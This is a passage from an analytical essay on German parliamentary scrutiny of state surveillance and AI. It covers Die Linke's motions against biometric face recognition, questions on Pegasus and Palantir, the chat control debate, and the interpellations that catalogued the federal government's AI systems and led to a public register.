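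Domscheit-Berg had left parliament by then, and Donata Vogtschmidt took up her motion. In *Für öffentliche Räume ohne automatisierte biometrische Erkennungssysteme*, Vogtschmidt, Bünger and colleagues (2026) repeat much of the 2024 text, including a wrong reference to Article 5(1)(d), which covers crime prediction in the final Act. But they cite the right clauses for a national ban and extend the argument to the internet. They also want the authorities to act against private face search engines such as PimEyes, and they concede that linking police data can be sensible if it respects fundamental rights.

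Their motion describes the database problem more carefully. An expert report for AlgorithmWatch concluded in 2025 that searching the internet for faces isn't practicable without a database. The Bundestag's research service largely agreed in January 2026, but it identified ways a database might still be legal. The ban covers only faces, not voices or gait. It may not apply if the authority collects pictures for a specific investigation or without using AI, and the whole Act exempts national security. AlgorithmWatch's 2024 claim that the searches were plainly illegal therefore seems too strong, although a general search of the internet for faces remains hard to reconcile with the Act.

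Four committees recommended rejecting the motion on 10 June 2026. The Bundestag's *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Digitales und Staatsmodernisierung* (2026) records that CDU/CSU and SPD voted against the motion in the lead committee, while the Greens and Die Linke voted for it. The AfD abstained, although it argued that the motion would block tools that could help fight crime.

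The only reason recorded for the CDU/CSU was that it was grateful for the government's work on the EU's changes to the AI Act. The SPD said that a bill already before parliament met the motion's main aims, and that developments in Europe had made the motion obsolete. The second point is doubtful, because the changes that took effect in July added bans on sexual images but did not change the rules on remote identification.

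The government's bills on digital investigation had gone from the cabinet to parliament. heise online's *Digital dragnet search* reports that more than 140,000 people had signed a petition against them. On 7 July 2026 Die Linke tabled another motion, *Nein zu biometrischen Massenerkennungssystemen*, in which Bünger, Vogtschmidt and colleagues (2026) object that the bills allow a search whenever it is "necessary" to clarify the facts of a case, which could make such searches a routine police method. They demand a ban on face recognition in public places and on the databases behind it, for companies as well as the state. The Greens' motion of the same day, *Rechtsstaat stärken, Grundrechte schützen* by von Notz, Mihalic and colleagues (2026), starts from the premise that the police need modern technical tools, though the Greens, like Die Linke, had supported the renewed ban a month earlier.

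### Palantir, state spyware and chat control

No statement by Domscheit-Berg on Palantir turned up. The American company's Gotham software combines data from separate police databases and searches it for connections. According to re:publica's *Always more Palantir laws*, five German states had authorised automated data analysis by 2026, and police in several states use Gotham for it. The federal government is divided over the software. Interior minister Alexander Dobrindt wants it for the Federal Police and the BKA, and his ministry cites the threat of terrorism and crime, according to the question reprinted in the Bundesregierung's *Zum möglichen Einsatz der Software der Firma Palantir bei der Bundespolizei* (2026). osna.fm's *German Justice Minister Declines Palantir Software for Federal Agencies* reports that justice minister Stefanie Hubig said in March 2026 that she did not expect federal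 agencies to adopt it, and warned of dangerous dependencies.

Domscheit-Berg has questioned the German government's secrecy about state spyware. German police may secretly install software on a suspect's device to read messages before the device encrypts them, or to search stored data. They can do this through security holes that the authorities keep secret, which leaves other people's devices vulnerable too. Jeffrey reports in *Germany's federal police agency secretly purchased and used controversial spyware 'Pegasus'* that the government confirmed to the interior committee behind closed doors that the BKA had bought Pegasus, made by the Israeli firm NSO Group, in 2019. In September 2023 Domscheit-Berg asked the interior ministry why members of the digital committee could not officially learn what was already on Wikipedia. She pointed out that the coalition had promised transparency and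 effective parliamentary control of spyware.

According to the Bundestag's *Protokollauszug der 44. Sitzung* (2023), state secretary Johann Saathoff answered that members could learn such things in suitable bodies, like the panel that oversees the intelligence services. He said that disclosure could make investigative tools less effective and that the government had to decide case by case. Domscheit-Berg replied that she was asking about a specific case, Pegasus, and he agreed only to check whether the ministry could answer her in classified form. Secrecy about how a tool works makes sense, but it is hard to justify for a purchase that the government has already confirmed to another committee. In August 2025 the Federal Constitutional Court declared the use of state spyware partly unconstitutional. The industry association Bitkom (2025) welcomed the ruling, which it read as allowing the use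 of spyware only for the most serious crimes, and said that parliament now had to amend the law.

Chat control is the critics' name for a European Commission proposal of May 2022 against child sexual abuse. Under the proposal, providers could have been ordered to search private messages. Encrypted services would have had to use client-side scanning, which checks content on the user's device before encryption. At the hearing in March 2023, Domscheit-Berg mostly asked questions, but she showed her dislike of having to show ID online when she asked how age checks would work for minors without papers, "however stupid" one finds the idea. She also asked Felix Reda of the GFF whether Germany would lose influence by rejecting the proposal outright, as the government claimed. Reda thought the opposite and advised the Bundestag to adopt a formal position under Article 23 of the Basic Law.

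Hartmann, the prosecutor, supported the aim of the proposal and wanted providers to keep searching their servers for known images. He rejected scanning on devices, saying that compromised encryption is in effect no encryption and that most offenders his office deals with don't encrypt their messages anyway. Elina Eickstädt of the Chaos Computer Club calculated that an error rate of one percent would produce ten million false reports a day from a billion messages. In October 2025 the Greens' site Grün Digital (2025) published a draft of the kind of position Reda had recommended. The following month, the EU member states agreed on a version of the proposal without compulsory scanning, but Das Parlament, the Bundestag's newspaper, reports that the opposition still wanted the government to commit to opposing chat control in the long term.

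## Questions about the federal government's own use of AI

Domscheit-Berg could ask about Pegasus because the police were already publicly known to have bought it, but there was no public list of most of the federal government's AI. Die Linke therefore asked every ministry and its agencies, in a series of minor interpellations, which AI they used and what for. The government answered the first in January 2022 (document 20/430) and another later that year (20/3020). Domscheit-Berg was the first signatory of the two large rounds that followed, which the government answered in May 2023 (20/6862) and July 2024 (20/12191).

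### From over 80 systems to over 200

Die Linke opened each new round with a total from the one before.

| Answers | Date of the answers | Die Linke's total |
|---|---|---|
| 20/430 and 20/3020 | January 2022 and later in 2022 | over 80 |
| 20/6862 and 20/8495 | May 2023 and later in 2023 | over 100 |
| 20/12191 | July 2024 | over 200 |

The party's dates are unreliable. *Einsatz Künstlicher Intelligenz im Geschäftsbereich der Bundesregierung*, the June 2024 questions from Domscheit-Berg, Sitte and colleagues, wrongly places the 2023 round in January. Their successors later made the same mistake with the 2024 round.

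The use of AI probably did grow, but these totals can't show by how much. In 2023 the federal government (Bundesregierung) said it was listing only cases where an authority deliberately and explicitly uses AI for decisions or pattern recognition. It considered a complete list impossible because many ordinary products, such as firewalls, now contain some AI. A year later it added word processing and other office software to its examples of such products. As suppliers build more AI into these programs, the count misses more of it. Agencies also don't apply the exclusion consistently, since one listed Microsoft's Copilot assistant.

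What counts as one entry also varies. The annex that the Bundesregierung (2024) published in July 2024 has 212 numbered rows, one of them blank. The weather service has one row for AI across its whole forecasting process, while the federal institute for materials research has fourteen rows. Some rows describe prototypes, feasibility studies or plans, so Die Linke's later figure of "over 200 in use" is too high for the systems on the list. The true number may still be higher, because the list leaves out the intelligence services and most built-in AI.

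### What she asked about each system

The 2024 interpellation has fourteen main questions, and the first alone has eleven parts. For each system, Domscheit-Berg and her co-signatories wanted to know:

- what problem it solves, what it produces, and whether a human makes the decision
- what data it uses, what data its developers trained it on, and whether an authority had collected the data for that purpose
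- which risk class it falls into and under which model, and whether a risk assessment had ever changed or stopped a project
- who built it, at what cost, and whether there was a public tender
- who evaluated it, where the results are, and, if nobody did, why not
- how far the authority recorded energy use or other sustainability criteria when choosing it, and whether the people who prepared its training data received a locally adequate wage.

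Some of the questions were repeats. Domscheit-Berg and colleagues asked "explicitly" for an answer about the problem each system solves because the government had left it out in 2023. They also asked the government to name its risk model instead of only referring to the AI Act again. Repeating questions every year is tedious, but it makes missing answers visible. The research ministry, which replied for the whole government, listed in the annex its own search engine for finding earlier interpellations similar to a new one, because members "often" ask similar questions.

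### An asylum interview and a fish

One row in the annex concerns software used by the asylum office. Officials there interview applicants and must pass anything relevant to security in the transcripts on to the security authorities. The software helps them find such passages. According to the federal government, it combines fixed rules with machine learning, and its developers trained it on hand-labelled passages. It processes about five sentences at a time, without any other information about the case, and marks those that seem relevant. An official then assesses the marked text, so the entry under fully automated decisions is "no".

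Suppose an applicant says that a militia abducted him and, two pages later, that it gave him a rifle and put him on a checkpoint. The software may mark the passage about the rifle because it doesn't take the earlier page into account. An official who reads the whole transcript can correct this, but one who is short of time may forward the passage, bringing the applicant to the attention of the security authorities. Officials may also miss relevant passages if they stop looking closely at those the software has not marked.

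As a precaution, asylum office staff and employees of IBM, which developed the system, trained officials for two days in groups of at most twenty. Those officials then trained colleagues in the branch offices. The course covered how to treat the software's suggestions responsibly. Whether the training is enough depends on how often the software is wrong and how often officials overrule it, so the questions about evaluation matter more here than the question of who decides.

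The system may count as high-risk under the AI Act, which lists AI that helps authorities examine asylum applications or assess the security risk a person poses. The office could argue that the system is exempt because marking text is only preparatory work, but this exemption does not apply if the system profiles people.

The other row covers the Federal Institute of Hydrology, which uses image recognition on underwater videos to detect fish, identify their species, classify how they swim and estimate their size. Misidentifying a species would make a statistic slightly wrong. Staff check the results in an app and can export them as a table. The people responsible taught themselves, and users get written instructions.

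The annex lists the fish software as fully automated and the asylum software as not, so this column is a poor guide to risk. It is also unreliable. A customs pilot project that rates reports of suspected money laundering is marked "yes", although according to its description it only supports the analysts. Another "yes" at customs is more worrying. It is for a neural network that determines whether two records in a security risk analysis refer to the same person. A wrong match could presumably link someone to a stranger's record.

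A fair objection to the questionnaire is that officials had to answer the same questions about the system for fish as about the one for asylum seekers, including questions about the wages of the people who prepared the training data. A shorter form for harmless systems would have saved work, but someone would first have had to sort the systems by risk, and the government had no common procedure for that.

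### What the government would not tell parliament

In 2023 the federal government refused to say which AI the federal police forces and intelligence services used. It argued that revealing even the type of software or the name of a manufacturer could lead people under observation to change how they communicate. It also refused to deposit the information in the Bundestag's office for classified documents, because it would not accept any risk of a leak.

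The 2024 answer gives more detailed reasons for keeping the intelligence services' use of AI secret. If others knew which data the services buy, they could falsify it before the sale. Hostile services could plant staff at a manufacturer or spy on the outside experts who evaluate a system. These are serious reasons for hiding data sources and suppliers, but weaker ones for hiding everything. The Bundesregierung conceded that purposes such as "image recognition" would surprise nobody, so it could have published a list of such purposes without the details.

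The government's 2024 annex disclosed some of the police information that it had said a year earlier it could not show even to a few members in confidence, so the first refusal went further than it needed to. The annex contains thirty rows on the Federal Police and the BKA, including translation, sorting images from seized phones and the BKA's face recognition system. For some tools, such as one that recognises weapons, it gives the purpose but withholds the method.

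Domscheit-Berg also asked twice how often the government had informed the responsible parliamentary bodies about the security authorities' AI. Both times the government replied that it reports continuously and when there is reason to. It gave no number, although a number would not have revealed any methods. Parliament can accept secrecy more easily if it knows that some of its members are checking in private, but it could not tell from this reply whether they were.

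### Risk assessment and the systems already running

In both rounds, Domscheit-Berg and her co-signatories wrote that the answers strengthened an impression that the government used AI without systematic risk assessment, evaluation or protection against discrimination. They complained that the government had not applied the recommendations of the inquiry commission on AI and other expert bodies.

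The government's own replies largely support them on risk assessment. Since 2022 it had referred to a test phase meant, among other things, to develop suitable risk classes. In 2023 it said this phase was continuing and pointed to voluntary guidelines for labour and social administration. In 2024 Domscheit-Berg asked which models it had tested, with what result, and when one would become compulsory. The government began its reply with AI's "immense" potential, referred her to the previous year's answer and said it was still examining what the AI Act's risk classes meant for the administration.

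The federal government had no common procedure for assessing the risks of its AI systems, so "without systematic risk assessment" is a fair description. Some uses are nevertheless subject to safeguards. At the federal IT security agency, an official qualified to be a judge has to approve the criteria by which software searches for attacks. Airport baggage scanners must meet performance standards set at European level.

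Her warning about older systems holds up less well. Domscheit-Berg and colleagues wrote that, as far as was known, all uses of AI that had begun before the Act came into force would remain unregulated, because the Act does not apply retroactively. The Commission's original draft did exempt older high-risk systems unless someone changed them significantly. The final Article 111 keeps this rule for private users but requires providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for public authorities to comply by 2 August 2030, even if nobody changes the system. The European Parliament had already passed this text when she submitted her questions in June 2024.

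"Unregulated" was also too strong for the years in between, because the Act's bans and data protection law apply to old systems as well as new ones. The cut-off was originally 2 August 2026, when most of the high-risk duties were due to start, not the day the Act entered into force. In its proposal for the 2026 amendments, the Commission tied the cut-off to the new start of those duties and left the 2030 deadline unchanged. Her concern was still justified as a complaint about delay, because under that wording an authority that introduces a high-risk system in the autumn of 2027 can run it for almost three years before the duties apply.

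### Discrimination, energy and low-paid work

Domscheit-Berg argues that software can discriminate because particular interests shape how companies and authorities develop and use it, and because the training data often contain society's prejudices. She considers it a mistake to assume, as people often do, that software is neutral and errs less than humans. Such discrimination matters more when the state uses the software, because someone who depends on a benefit or a residence permit can't go to another provider.

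Discrimination is a main theme of her preamble, but none of the fourteen questions in 2024 directly addressed how an authority had tested a system for it. In 2025, her successors asked how each authority had examined the risk of discrimination against groups such as women, Black people and people with disabilities, and whether it had considered alternatives without that risk.

She wanted manufacturers to state how much electricity a model needs for training and operation, and how much greenhouse gas this causes. The government would have to use these figures as a criterion when buying AI or funding AI projects. Her demand goes further than the AI Act, which requires developers of general-purpose models to document their energy use for the supervisory authorities but not to tell their customers. Reporting these figures would hardly be worth the effort for many systems in the annex, since a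 small model that predicts groundwater levels uses very little electricity. It makes more sense for the large language models that ministries were beginning to test.

The question about wages concerns the people who label training data, often in poor countries and sometimes working with disturbing material. A ministry that buys a finished product can hardly find out what they earned, and often doesn't even know what the training data were. The BKA uses an OpenAI model to match images with descriptions and lists its training data as "unknown". The maker of the BKA's face recognition system treats the details of training as a trade secret. Such an authority can test the results for bias but can't look for the cause.

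### Strategies, money and suppliers

The interpellations also covered progress on the government's AI plans. In May 2023 the Bundesregierung reported that it had provided €3.5 billion in additional money for its 2018 to 2025 AI strategy and had spent €1.28 billion of it, or 37 percent after roughly two thirds of the period. Another €1.5 billion was committed, which left about €720 million without a project. The government pays out research grants over several years, so the low spending doesn't by itself mean failure. The money was also for promoting AI in Germany generally, so it doesn't indicate what the ministries' own systems cost.

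The new institutions are better evidence of slow progress. In an earlier written question, Domscheit-Berg had asked about an advisory centre for AI in the federal administration (BeKI) and a body to assess the algorithms of the security authorities (ABOS). In 2024 she asked about both again, along with a competence centre promised in the data strategy and an AI platform for federal staff. She wanted to know how their tasks differed and how the government would avoid duplication. The competence centre had been working since June 2023, but BeKI was still being set up and ABOS was not finished. The government answered her question about the division of tasks only by referring her to its descriptions of each project.

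ABOS would be the most useful of these for her purposes, since it could in principle check systems that parliament may not know about. In November 2025 the government described ABOS's progress in the same two sentences it had used in July 2024.

Her questions about contractors and tenders reflect her wider concern with digital sovereignty, the state's ability to control and change its IT without depending on a particular supplier. She said the coalition had almost never kept its promise to commission open-source software. The annex shows a more mixed picture for AI. IBM built the asylum office's system and one agency uses Copilot, but the economics ministry was testing a model from the German company Aleph Alpha, and the research ministry ran open models.

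Using an American company's AI model doesn't always make an authority dependent on that company. The BKA's transcription software is based on Whisper, a speech recognition model that OpenAI has released for anyone to download and run on their own computers. An authority can keep using such a model even if the company raises its prices or withdraws it. But the authority still doesn't find out what data the model was trained on, so open code solves only part of the problem Domscheit-Berg was asking about.

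### A public register

A register of the AI systems used by government would make many of these questions unnecessary. Domscheit-Berg pointed out that the Netherlands has had a national one since 2022, and asked whether Germany planned one for all levels of government or at least for federal authorities. In July 2024 the federal government replied that it was developing a "marketplace of AI possibilities" to help authorities find and reuse each other's systems, and was considering including a transparency register. The government emphasized saving work within the administration, whereas Domscheit-Berg wanted outsiders to be able to check how the administration used AI.

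After Domscheit-Berg left parliament, Sonja Lemke led Die Linke's next round of questions. In its answer of November 2025 (21/2892), the Bundesregierung (2025) no longer listed each system's purpose, method and data. It referred the questioners to the marketplace, known as MaKI, which was now public and also showed the systems' risk classes. Five states and some municipalities had tried it out, and the government called it the basis of a national transparency register for the whole administration. Anyone can now look up information that used to require an interpellation, but authorities can change the database entries later, which they can't do with a printed answer.

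Lemke and her colleagues described the register as voluntary and asked for a complete and compulsory one. The federal government answered that the ministries had agreed rules for entering systems, with exceptions for security and secrecy, and that these rules were still in force, but it did not promise to make registration a legal duty. It also extended its refusal to answer questions to cover the defence ministry. It said each authority now classifies the risk of its own systems under the AI Act, with advice from the Federal Network Agency and BeKI.

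In Die Linke's motion of March 2026, *Gesellschaftliche Risiken von KI-Anwendungen ernst nehmen* (21/4758), Lemke, Bünger and colleagues (2026) object that authorities had not classified some systems at all and had rated all the others, including chatbots, as low or minimal risk. They are right that a chatbot generally belongs above the lowest level, but this only means the authority has to make clear that people are talking to a machine. An ordinary information chatbot does not become high-risk. A missing classification is more serious, because without one an authority can't know which duties it has.

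The motion calls for a public register that includes the risk assessments, and for a review of every AI system in the federal administration. Lemke and colleagues go further than Domscheit-Berg had in her questions. They want the administration to limit generative AI to uses whose benefit justifies the environmental impact, and to use no AI where there is a danger of discrimination. They cite a well-known example from the Netherlands, a country that Domscheit-Berg had held up as a model of transparency. In the Dutch benefits scandal, authorities unlawfully reclaimed money from people whose names did not seem Dutch.

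The AI Act will add a European database where public authorities must register their use of most high-risk systems once the postponed duties apply. However, entries for law enforcement, migration and asylum go into a section that the public can't see. If the asylum office's software counts as high-risk, its entry will be less accessible than its row in the 2024 annex.
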